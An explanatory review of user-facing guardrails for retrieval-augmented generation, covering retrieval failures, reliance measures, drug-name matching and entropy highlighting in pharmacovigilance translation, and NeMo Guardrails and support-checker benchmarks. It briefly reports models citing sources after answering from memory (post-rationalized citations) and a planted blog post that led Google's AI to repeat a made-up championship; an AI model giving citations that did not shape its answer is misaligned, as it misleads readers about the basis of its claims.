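# Guardrails that help users detect and correct errors in retrieval-based language model systems, and how well they work

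## How retrieval-based systems go wrong and what a guardrail for users does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers use it to give a model material that its training did not cover, such as a company's internal files, a hospital's guidelines or this morning's news. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, draw on web pages in this way. Retrieval makes fabrication less common, but the model can still hallucinate, which means writing fluent text that is false or that the available source does not support. Users cannot tell this text from sound text by how it looks on the screen.

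Designers therefore add features for the reader, such as source links, quoted passages, confidence labels, warnings and highlighted words. People may like these features and trust a system more for having them, but there is less evidence on whether they end up with fewer errors than the number of published systems would suggest. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG in health care and found that 140 had tested their systems only offline. The other 17 reported some evaluation in a clinical workflow, a prospective trial or a live deployment.

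### How an answer comes about, and where it fails

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into short passages, called chunks, and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the program converts it the same way and fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Many systems then use a second model to move the most relevant chunks to the top, which is called reranking. The best few chunks go to the language model along with the question, and the model writes the answer.

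Some systems search more than once. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) presents CORA, an assistant for dermatologists. CORA checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient and, if they are not, rewrites the query and searches again.

Some systems write the answer first and then look for a document to cite for it, while others prompt the model to cite passages as it writes (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*).

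Each of these steps can fail. First, the collection may not contain the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of a kind common in industry and catalogued its mistakes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. When they asked how much the company Green Fields had raised in December 2018, the system answered that the company had raised nothing. The retrieved text covered 2018 but contained no information about fundraising, so the system should have said that the documents did not answer the question.

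An outdated collection can do the same damage. A New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a news story about it. Outdated documents would explain that answer, but outsiders cannot confirm this because they cannot see exactly what text Google feeds to the model.

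Sometimes the search misses an answer that is in the collection. Leung and colleagues asked a system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The sentence about the Pacific Ocean that answered the question was in a chunk that referred only to "the country". Splitting the text had separated that phrase from the country's name, so the search program scored the chunk as irrelevant. The model instead gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography.

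The model can also misread a passage it receives. When asked about the sentences of two defendants, the system correctly gave four years for the first, but reported that the second had 30 days to appeal instead of giving the five-year sentence.

The last kind of failure is a citation that does not support the claim beside it. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, with three links. The museum opened in May 1986. The links led to a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

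Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions through their pipeline, and an automatic grader marked 832 answers as wrong. Their classifier traced 239 of these to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to the writing of the answer. Only 34 were outright fabrications. These figures are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible step in only 58% of the cases they compared, and the humans blamed retrieval more often. The responsible step matters for guardrail design because a reader who opens the cited passage can discover that the model misread it, but has little chance of discovering that a better passage existed and never reached the model.

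### Supported is not the same as true

A claim is *supported* if the cited or retrieved text states or implies it, and *true* if it matches the facts. Supported and unsupported claims can each be true or false, as these examples from Wallat and colleagues and from the New York Times article show.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited text supports it** | Berlin is the capital of Germany, with a citation to a page that gives Berlin as the capital | A BBC podcast host leads the field of hot-dog-eating tech journalists, with a citation of a championship the host made up |
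| **The cited text does not support it** | Berlin is the capital of Germany, with a citation to a page about Berlin's nightlife | There is no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, with a link to the list of inductees that includes Ma |

The hot-dog case was a deliberate test. Thomas Germain, the podcast host, published a blog post about an invented South Dakota championship and put himself in first place. Within a day, Google was repeating the result. A reader who clicked through to the post would have found that it matched Google's answer, so only a second, independent source could have revealed the hoax.

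Comparing an answer with its source would expose the Yo-Yo Ma error. It would also flag the nightlife citation, even though Berlin is the capital. Even a perfect detector of unsupported claims would flag some true statements and miss some false ones that the source supports.

The gap between correctness and support can be large. Oumi, an AI startup that tested AI Overviews on a benchmark of factual questions, found that about 91% contained the correct answer but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Oumi judged correctness on the question alone but judged support on every additional claim in the overview.

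A model may also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree, so that the citation is correct but the passage had no influence on the answer. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were of this type, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) has since reproduced the test with an added control. This makes little difference to a single claim if the reader opens the link and finds the statement there, but it means that readers cannot infer from good citations that a system is working from its documents.

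### What a guardrail for users has to achieve

Engineers mostly use "guardrail" for something the user never sees. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* describes guardrails as "programmable, rule-based systems positioned between users and foundational models". *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives an example, a system called MEDIC that extracts the parts of a medication direction and compares them with a catalogue. If the extracted verb is "apply" and the catalogue has "take", MEDIC stops and offers no suggestion.

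A *user-facing guardrail* is a feature added around a model to help a person notice, check and correct its errors, while leaving the decision to that person. A participant in a study by Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025), *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, objected that a system that can tell an answer is wrong should just give the right one. Sometimes it should, but most checks provide only evidence that something may be wrong, not the correct answer, and some of what they flag is fine. A person can help at that point, but only if they act on the warning.

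*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard checks from soft ones. A *hard check* is a yes-or-no test that stops or reroutes any output that fails it, such as a rule that every drug name in a translation must also appear in the original. A *soft check* gives a graded signal of possible error, such as a score for how uncertain the model was about each word, which a person sees or uses to decide what to review first. A soft check becomes a hard one once someone picks a cutoff score and lets the program block everything beyond it. A strict cutoff catches more errors but also produces more *false alarms*, meaning flags on correct output.

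Whatever form the guardrail takes, four things must happen before it removes an error:

1. The guardrail exposes the error, by putting something on the screen that a user could act on.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user checks the claim and judges it correctly.
4. The user puts the error right, or at least discards the answer.

Users don't always ask for a correction when they notice an error, and they often don't check the answer at all. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, researchers planted errors in a model's responses. Participants who received no clarifying questions said they had noticed the specific problem in 50% of the faulty responses, but they named it in their request for changes in only 38%. Checking was rarer in one condition of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which gave people information about the model's uncertainty. They clicked links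 in about 20% of trials when the model was wrong and 12% when it was right.

Because each step can only work on what the previous one let through, the shares multiply:

*errors corrected = errors made × share exposed × share of those noticed × share of those checked and judged correctly × share of those put right*

In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. An automatic check flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only 47% of the 170 flags are right. Every user sees the flags, but they check only 30% of them, which covers 24 of the flagged errors. They recognise 80% of the errors they check, or about 19. If they fix all of those, 81 of the original 100 errors remain.

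A perfect detector, one that flagged all 100 errors, would raise the number corrected from 19 to 24. Persuading users to check 60% of flags instead of 30%, with the same detector, would raise it to 38. Research that focuses only on better detection may therefore be misdirected, at least for products whose users rarely check flags.

The example also shows why flags tend to lose value as the underlying system improves. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the check still catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers. It catches 16 errors and raises 98 false alarms, so only 14% of its flags are right. Users who find that six out of seven flags are wrong have good reason to ignore them. When errors are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real catches, which is known as the base-rate problem.

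### Measuring whether people rely on the right answers

A guardrail can cause errors as well as help people fix them. For instance, someone might accept a false answer because its citation looks convincing, or abandon a correct one because of a false alarm. *Overreliance* means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

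Researchers have often asked people how much they trust a system instead of measuring whether they catch its errors. Trust is a poor substitute because bad citations can raise it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random, though trust was lower when participants checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population, also found that links raised trust even when they were incorrect or hallucinated.

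Average accuracy is a better measure because it depends on whether people were right, but it adds gains and losses together. In the CORA study, 46 doctors made 736 decisions, and their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's answers and sources. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones, which can't be seen from the average alone. Most people would accept that trade, although the 23 lost answers might have harmed patients if the cases had been real.

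Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that keep the gains and losses apart. The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final one. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) are

*RAIR = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right*

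*RSR = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong*

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. Someone who accepts everything the AI offers has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who ignores it entirely has the reverse. It is essential to record the person's answer before they see the AI's advice, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the advice caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

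Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had driven it highlighted. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR barely differed, at 72% and 69%. The highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice. Measuring trust alone would not have revealed this, because the two groups' ratings were nearly the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Final accuracy did not differ significantly either, at 54% and 56%.

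The two ratios, RAIR and RSR, miss an important kind of error in RAG. Someone who types a question into a search engine usually has no answer yet. If the system gives a false answer and the person believes it, RSR doesn't count the error, because the person had no correct first answer to abandon. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and compared the competing measures. When the person starts out wrong, the AI is wrong too, and the person stays wrong, the older measures count this as overreliance, while the newer RAIR and RSR leave it out. The two ratios suit a doctor or lawyer who forms a view before consulting the AI. For ordinary search, the share of wrong answers that people accept is probably more informative.

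## Drug safety reports: checking names against a dictionary and marking uncertain words

The first case comes from drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance. Drug companies receive reports of harm that may have come from a medicine or vaccine, and specialists read them to look for side effects that pre-approval trials did not reveal. The reports arrive in many languages, so someone has to translate them first. Hakim and colleagues at GSK and Harvard trained a language model to translate Japanese reports into English and added three guardrails. The figures below come from their preprint, revised in September 2024. *Scientific Reports* published a journal version, *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, in July 2025.

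This system rewrites a single report in English, without retrieving anything. Its guardrails still apply to RAG, because they need only a source text, an output and the probability the model gave each word. In RAG, the retrieved passages are the source text.

### The translator and its mistakes

The team further trained mT5-XL, a multilingual model, on 131,037 past reports in Japanese, Spanish, French and German, each paired with a contractor's English version. They added 40,000 ordinary sentence pairs. The input combined a report's free text with database fields such as the patient's age, the suspected product and the seriousness of the reaction.

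The main test used 210 Japanese cases from a 20-year period, with priority given to serious ones. Bilingual experts first reviewed the contractor's translations to establish a reference. For each case, two drug safety specialists then compared the model's translation with that reference, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

In the text of their preprint, Hakim and colleagues report that 59% of the model's translations had errors in drug names and 66% had errors in adverse events. (An adverse event is any unwanted medical event after a person takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it.) Their results table has slightly higher figures, which appear below with the guardrail that could in principle expose each kind of error.

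| Error in the translation | Share of 210 cases | Guardrail that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event wrong or missing, or wrong outcome | 71% | Name matching, if the event's name has changed or disappeared |
| Wrong dates or times | 64% | Highlighting only |
| Nonsensical phrases | 64% | Highlighting only |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 60% | Name matching, for names only |
| Contradictions | 41% | Highlighting only |
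| Wrong interval between drug and reaction | 23% | Highlighting only |
| Wrong dosage | 16% | Highlighting only |

The specialists judged only 73 of the 210 translations (35%) clinically accurate. A current model would probably do much better, so these rates are a poor guide to machine translation today, but they show how much of the problem each guardrail could address. Dates were wrong about as often as drug names, but no rule compared the dates in the two texts, even though a program can match dates at least as easily as names.

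An earlier pilot had much better results. A reviewer found drug errors in only two of 20 translations (10%) and judged 16 acceptable overall. If the true rate had been 60%, a random sample of 20 would have included two or fewer translations with drug errors about five times in a million, so chance cannot explain the gap. Either the pilot cases were easier or the grading was more lenient. Small samples can therefore mislead in ways that no margin of error covers, and the main result for the drug name check also rests on 20 cases.

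### Rejecting documents that are not reports

The first guardrail screens documents before the model translates them. It is a soft check that works in three steps:

1. The model converts each word or word fragment (a token) of the incoming document into an embedding, and the program averages these into one embedding for the whole document.
2. The program measures the straight-line distance from this embedding to those of past reports, and keeps the distances to the nearest few.
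3. If the document lies too far from its nearest neighbours, the program discards it or flags it for a person.

The distance between two embeddings *x* and *y* is *√[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]*, with one term for each number in the list.

Hakim and colleagues tested how well the distance score separated 80 real reports from 25 unsuitable documents: 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles, seven fake case reports in a format similar to the real ones, two unrelated Japanese texts and two texts in other languages. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen unsuitable document had about an 80% chance of getting a higher distance score than a randomly chosen real report. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

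That is a modest score for a test in which more than half of the unsuitable documents were encyclopedia articles. Distance also measures only whether a document resembles earlier reports, and a well-made fake would resemble them too. More seriously, a genuine report of a new kind of reaction may look unlike anything in the collection. Drug safety monitoring exists to find such reports, so automatically discarding distant documents could lose some of the most valuable ones. Sending those documents to a person avoids this but adds review work.

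A RAG system can use the same calculation to decline a question when even the nearest passage is far away. This would help with questions on subjects the collection does not cover, but it would have helped little with the question about Green Fields' fundraising, because the retrieved text was close to the topic.

### Matching the names in both texts

The second guardrail is a hard check, which Hakim and colleagues justify with an idea from patient safety. Medical organisations in the United States and Britain use the term *never event* for a serious incident that proper safeguards should always prevent, such as a severe allergic reaction to a drug the patient should not have received. Hospitals use safeguards intended to stop every never event, rather than aiming for a low average rate.

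Hakim and colleagues treat a wrong drug name in a safety report as the same kind of failure. The error can link a patient's injury to a medicine the patient never took and leave out the medicine that might have caused it. They want to stop such errors before a reviewer reads the translation. They argue that even a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name might later misremember it as part of the case.

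The check compares two lists. A program searches the Japanese report and the English translation for every drug name in GSK's own dictionary, which also links brand names to generic ones. It then looks for names that appear in one text and not the other:

*mismatches = names only in the report + names only in the translation*

If, for example, a report says a patient took warfarin and amoxicillin but the translation lists warfarin and ampicillin, the program finds amoxicillin only in the report and ampicillin only in the translation. Either mismatch is enough to flag the translation. In the system the team envisaged, the case would then leave normal processing, and a person or another program would correct it. Reviewers would see matched drugs in green and unmatched ones in red. A parallel search looks for adverse events using the roughly 28,000 preferred terms of MedDRA, a standard medical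 dictionary, with matched events in blue and unmatched ones in yellow.

To test the drug check, the team drew 20 of the 210 cases at random and examined the drug errors the specialists had marked. The check flagged every drug name the model had invented, but it missed some misspelled names because one correct spelling is enough for a match. If the translation contains only "warfarn", the program finds no English match for the warfarin in the report and flags an error. If the translation also spells the drug correctly somewhere, the program finds its match there and ignores "warfarn", which is not in its dictionary.

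Because the check only recognizes names in its dictionary, it would also miss an added name that belongs to no real drug, unless that name had replaced a real one. This evidently did not happen in the sample, where the check flagged every invented name, but it could happen elsewhere.

Adverse events proved harder to match than drugs. Hakim and colleagues calculated a miss rate, the share of terms in one text with no match in the other. They expected it to be zero for the contractor's human translations, but many had a high miss rate for events. The team suggests this is likely because event names contain more ordinary words, which translators can render in several ways. If a translator writes "threw up" for vomiting, the translation is correct, but a search for the dictionary term would not find it.

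Some of the mismatches may have been real errors, since the bilingual experts judged that only 125 of the 210 human translations (60%) captured the original meaning well enough. Without a count of how many flags were right, nobody can say how much needless work the event check would create. If it blocked every translation it flagged, it would probably stop many sound ones. Showing yellow marks on a screen instead would cause less disruption, provided that false alarms did not lead reviewers to ignore the marks.

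A translation can be wrong even when every drug name matches. It could swap the drug suspected of causing the reaction with another the patient took, or drop the "no" from "no liver failure". The specialists found translations that misstated which drugs a patient was taking alongside the suspected one, and others that omitted the assessment of what had caused the reaction.

More rules can close some of these gaps. MEDIC, the system in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, also withholds a suggestion when a direction lacks essential information or contains several values for a component that should have one. But rules have a limit, as a later test of clinical models shows. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) put five rule-based checks around several language models, including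 whether the output was complete and whether the model had exceeded its authority. Outputs that failed and could not be repaired went to a clinician instead of the user.

In their largest test, on 2,935 scenarios drawn from hospital records, no output that reached the user broke a rule, because the system withheld any that failed its checks. An emergency physician then reviewed 30 of the outputs that had passed and judged five potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. All five contained errors of clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, that no rule covered. Because only one doctor reviewed 30 outputs, the estimated rate of potentially harmful outputs is rough (the 95% interval runs from 7% to 34%), though clearly above zero.

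A translation should preserve every drug in the report, so a mismatch in either direction suggests an error. A RAG answer may properly leave out most of what the retrieved passages mention, so only a name that is in the answer but not in the passages is suspicious. A match is also weaker evidence of correctness in RAG, because five passages may contain dozens of names, and the model can attach the wrong one to a claim without the check flagging it. *Confident but unsupported* points out that an answer about drug-induced liver injury can cite valid records and still overstate what they show. Detecting such overstatement requires comparing meanings, which general support checkers attempt to do.

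### What 20 cases can show about an error that must never happen

A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fairly leaky check. Suppose the check misses a share *p* of invented names, each independently of the others. The chance that it catches all *n* of them is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

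Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *n* = 20, it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact calculation gives 14%. A check that missed one invented name in seven would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

Even that figure is generous, because the 20 cases provide 20 independent tests only if each contains an invented name. Many drug errors in these translations were of other kinds, such as misspellings or confusion between brand and generic names. The exact bounds for different numbers of invented names are as follows.

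| Invented names, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

GSK's database holds more than four million cases, so even small error rates matter. If a model invented a drug name in one report in 100, 100,000 reports would contain 1,000 invented names, and a check that missed 14% of them would let 140 through.

A good reply to this is that the check follows a fixed rule, whereas a statistical detector catches names with some probability. We don't need a sample of 3,000 to establish that the check will trip whenever the translation contains a correctly spelled drug name from the dictionary and the program finds no counterpart in the report.

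The reply is right if its conditions hold, but it leaves open how often they fail. The model may produce names outside the dictionary, and the dictionary may link a brand to the wrong generic or lack a spelling that Japanese doctors use. A useful test would plant misspelled, obsolete and nonexistent names in translations and count how many get through. Until someone does that, the claim in the preprint's abstract that the guardrails work by "eliminating the occurrence of key errors" is too strong. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the check reliably stops one common form of one error.

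### Marking the words the model was unsure of

The third guardrail tries to catch everything else. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If one token has nearly all the probability, the model is confident. If many tokens share it, the model is not. Entropy puts a number on this spread:

*H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)*

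Here *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and with logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. Imagine a vocabulary of only four words at two points in a translation:

- After "The patient took", the model gives "aspirin" 97% and three other drugs 1% each. The entropy is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits.
- After "and developed a", the model gives "rash" 50%, "reaction" 25%, "blister" 12.5% and "swelling" 12.5%. The entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits.

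The program ranks the tokens in a translation by entropy and highlights the most uncertain 10% in red. The top 1% get the strongest shade, the next 4% a medium one and the remaining 5% the lightest.

The example also shows how this method can miss errors and mark correct words. If the Japanese report said ibuprofen, "aspirin" is a dangerous error, but the program leaves it unmarked because the model gave it a high probability. The word "rash" may be correct and still be marked because several other words could have followed. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, which can be only loosely related to whether the translation is faithful to the report.

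Hakim and colleagues averaged the entropy over each translation and compared the averages with the specialists' verdicts. Clinically accurate translations had higher entropy than inaccurate ones (*p* = 0.003 after correction for multiple comparisons), the opposite of what would be expected if uncertainty signaled errors. Translations with fewer drug errors also tended to have higher entropy. Reviewing the most uncertain translations first would therefore have meant starting with the better ones.

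The team suggest that the model may have been most confident on the cases it was likely to get wrong. Repetition may also have contributed. Repeated information was among the more frequent faults in the translations. Once a model starts repeating itself, it usually gives the next repeated word a very high probability, so a bad translation of this kind would have low average entropy. The preprint does not test either explanation.

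Hakim and colleagues still regard entropy as a potentially useful, if subtle, signal. They could be right, because the inverted result concerns averages over whole translations, while the highlighting is based on differences between words within one translation. The most uncertain words in a text could still be the most likely to be wrong, even if bad translations have lower entropy overall. But the only evidence on this point is one example, in which the team compared the highlighted passages with a specialist's list of errors. A proper test would measure, across all 210 cases, how many of the errors were highlighted and how much of the highlighting covered errors.

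Another problem is that the program always marks the top tenth in red, so a flawless translation gets as much red as one full of mistakes. Reviewers can see where to look first, but they can't tell from the amount of colour whether the text needs close attention. A fixed entropy cutoff would let the amount vary, but with this model it would probably have put more red on the better translations.

### Whether reviewers corrected more errors

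The interface was meant to help qualified reviewers find and resolve specific errors, but Hakim and colleagues did not run a trial of people using it. The specialists in the study graded translations rather than correcting them with and without the guardrails, so the results show which errors the guardrails expose, but not how many of them reviewers would correct. Highlighting could even do harm if reviewers read the red words carefully and skim the rest, which contains the errors the model made with high confidence. In experiments on highlighted text in other settings, readers' responses differed from one design to another.

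Drug safety research has mostly not filled this gap. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies and found that most tested models on past data or benchmarks, or were proofs of concept. Few studies examined real use prospectively, and the models' recurring faults included invented drug names.

Companies have also used similar tools. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes an experiment in which GPT-4 extracted data from case documents. The system filled in a form and highlighted the extracted key terms in a copy of the source so that reviewers could compare the two. Four experienced professionals worked either with the prefilled fields or entirely by hand. The prefilled fields saved about 20 minutes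 per case (39%), and on average 2.4 of the 69.4 extracted values needed manual correction. The reported results do not include how many wrong values remained after review, so the time saved could reflect easier checking or less checking.

The same report covers a translation assistant for adverse event reports that has been in use since 2021. It began with Portuguese, where it reduced translation effort by about 30%, and later expanded to five more languages. Its main guardrail is a human translator who checks every output. Fewer than 10% of outputs now need correction, and the team is considering checking only a sample.

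That correction rate is encouraging, but it counts only the errors that translators caught. If they have grown used to good output and read it less closely, the rate will fall even if the translations do not improve. Before reducing the checks, the company could plant known errors in some translations and see how many the translators find. It would also need to decide how to protect the reports outside the sample. An automatic name check could catch some errors there, but no translator would read those reports afterward, so any wrong drug name it missed would be much more likely to stay in the safety record.

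## NeMo Guardrails and other automatic checks of answers against their sources

To compare meanings and not just names, developers use a second model to check whether the retrieved text supports the answer. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to language model systems, includes a check built for RAG.

### One answer's path through the check

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how long parental leave lasts. The search finds a policy that gives 12 weeks, but the model writes 16. If the developer has set up the check as NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes, four things happen:

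1. The toolkit keeps the retrieved chunks, including the leave policy, as evidence.
2. It sends the evidence and the answer to a checking model. The prompt asks whether the evidence entails the answer, tells the model not to rely on outside knowledge, and allows only "yes" or "no".
3. It converts the reply into a score, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
4. If the score is below 0.5, the assistant refuses to respond.

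The employee never sees the false figure of 16 weeks, but doesn't get the correct figure of 12 either, even though the system retrieved it. A refusal with a link to the policy would be more useful.

This check blocks answers outright and errs on the side of caution. If the checking model uses up its token allowance before reaching a verdict, the toolkit scores the answer 0 and blocks it. But the check runs only where the developer has switched it on, which might be for questions about a report but not for small talk. The standard flow does not mark answers that pass, so users cannot tell them from unchecked ones.

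The toolkit has a separate check for answers generated without source documents. It has the model answer the same question again, twice by default, and checks whether the extra answers agree with the first. If they don't, the developer can block the answer or show it with the warning "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate." The warning lets users decide whether to trust the answer but doesn't tell them which part may be wrong.

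### Prompted models and trained checkers

Prompting a general model to check answers takes almost no work, since any capable model can be used. But NVIDIA warns that the result depends heavily on how well the model follows the prompt, and its *Guardrails Library* recommends the example prompts only as a starting point.

Developers can instead add AlignScore to NeMo Guardrails, a model trained specifically to check answers against their sources. AlignScore takes a passage and an answer and returns a score from 0 to 1. It is trained to give a high score only when the passage contains all the information in the answer and contradicts none of it.

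NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* compares the two approaches on 100 correct answers and 100 altered ones. AlignScore's larger version accepted 87% of the correct answers and caught 90% of the altered ones, taking 46 milliseconds per answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct accepted 92% but caught only 69%, while the closely related GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 76% and caught 89%. Gemini 1.0 Pro did best overall, accepting 92% and catching 93%, but took about 15 times as long as AlignScore. These results date from 2023 and 2024, and the prompted models are now obsolete. Swapping one general model for another can probably still change the kind of error the check makes, even if the prompt stays the same.

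A more recent comparison favours trained checkers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to correct answers and measured how closely the drop in each method's scores matched the number of errors. Prompted judges generally did worse than a pipeline that split answers into sentences and checked each one with a trained entailment model. However, the models tested were small or old, so the result may not hold for the best current ones. The test also compared answers with reference answers instead of retrieved passages.

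### How many errors current checkers catch

The main public benchmark for support checkers is LLM-AggreFact. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human label of supported or unsupported. The headline score is balanced accuracy:

*balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2*

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a system that combines the verdicts of three commercial models. It scored 79.5%, level with the best single model on the leaderboard in mid-November. Random guessing would score 50%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they finalized the system before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

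Two checkers can have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested two models on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model, had a balanced accuracy of 73.8%, and Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, had 73.3%. But GPT-6 Astra approved 14% of the unsupported claims, while Jev approved 23%. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra also rejected more of the supported claims.

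| Test | Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson, 2,992 claims | GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| | Its first model alone | 67.8% | 10.5% |
| | Its general frontier model alone | 79.5% | 20.3% |
| Do Rosario and Atef, 495 claims | GPT-6 Astra | 85.9% | 26.6% |
| | Jev | 76.8% | 18.2% |

The two tests average their results differently, so rows can be compared only within the same test. Each of the five checkers misses between a seventh and a third of unsupported claims, and the ones that miss fewer raise more false alarms. Cost also matters to a company that checks every answer. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, and Jev cost about five cents.

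Results vary widely with the material. On RAGTruth, a dataset of RAG-style answers, GauntletScore caught 91% of unsupported claims. On summaries of full news articles, it caught 33 of 57, compared with 21 for its first model alone. Many of those summaries were correct apart from one detail, such as a wrong time, which is easy to miss when judging a whole summary at once. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, all the leading systems scored around 60%, not far above chance. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, argues that a detector's score describes the detector and the benchmark together. A hospital or law firm would therefore need to test a checker on its own documents before relying on a leaderboard score.

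### What moving the cutoff does for the user

A checker that gives a graded score lets the developer choose how much support to require. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) show the effect of this choice in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They split answers from RAGTruth into claims, had a model estimate the probability that the source supported each one, and flagged every claim below a cutoff. Human annotators had marked 1,206 of the 6,921 claims as containing unsupported text.

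| Cutoff | Claims flagged | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 79% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 86% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 91% | 33% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.90 catches 146 more errors but also flags 1,119 more sound claims, nearly eight for each extra error. Users lose those claims if the system blocks what it flags. If it shows warnings instead, two out of three warnings will be wrong.

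These claims came from answers that another detector had already flagged, so errors were unusually common. In the RAGTruth part of Hobbs and Hinson's test, only 8% of claims were unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 15% of the supported ones, producing about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms. Its first model alone caught only 79% of the unsupported claims, but nearly half of its flags were right, compared with about a third of GauntletScore's. A reader might reasonably prefer the first model alone for that reason, even though GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy here.

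Simple rules can also reject supported claims. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. Across the whole benchmark, that rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

The best cutoff depends on what happens to a flagged answer. An NVIDIA example for customer service withholds any answer that scores below 0.7 and offers to connect the customer to another agent. In one exchange, the model replied that it could not provide a phone number. The reply seemed appropriate but scored 0.45, so the customer never saw it. A false alarm like this does little harm if a person takes over promptly, but it would be more annoying if the customer got only a refusal.

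### Why a wrong document gets through

Now suppose the company has raised parental leave to 16 weeks, but the collection still holds the old policy of 12 weeks. The model answers 12 weeks. Even a perfect support checker would pass this outdated answer, because the evidence supports it.

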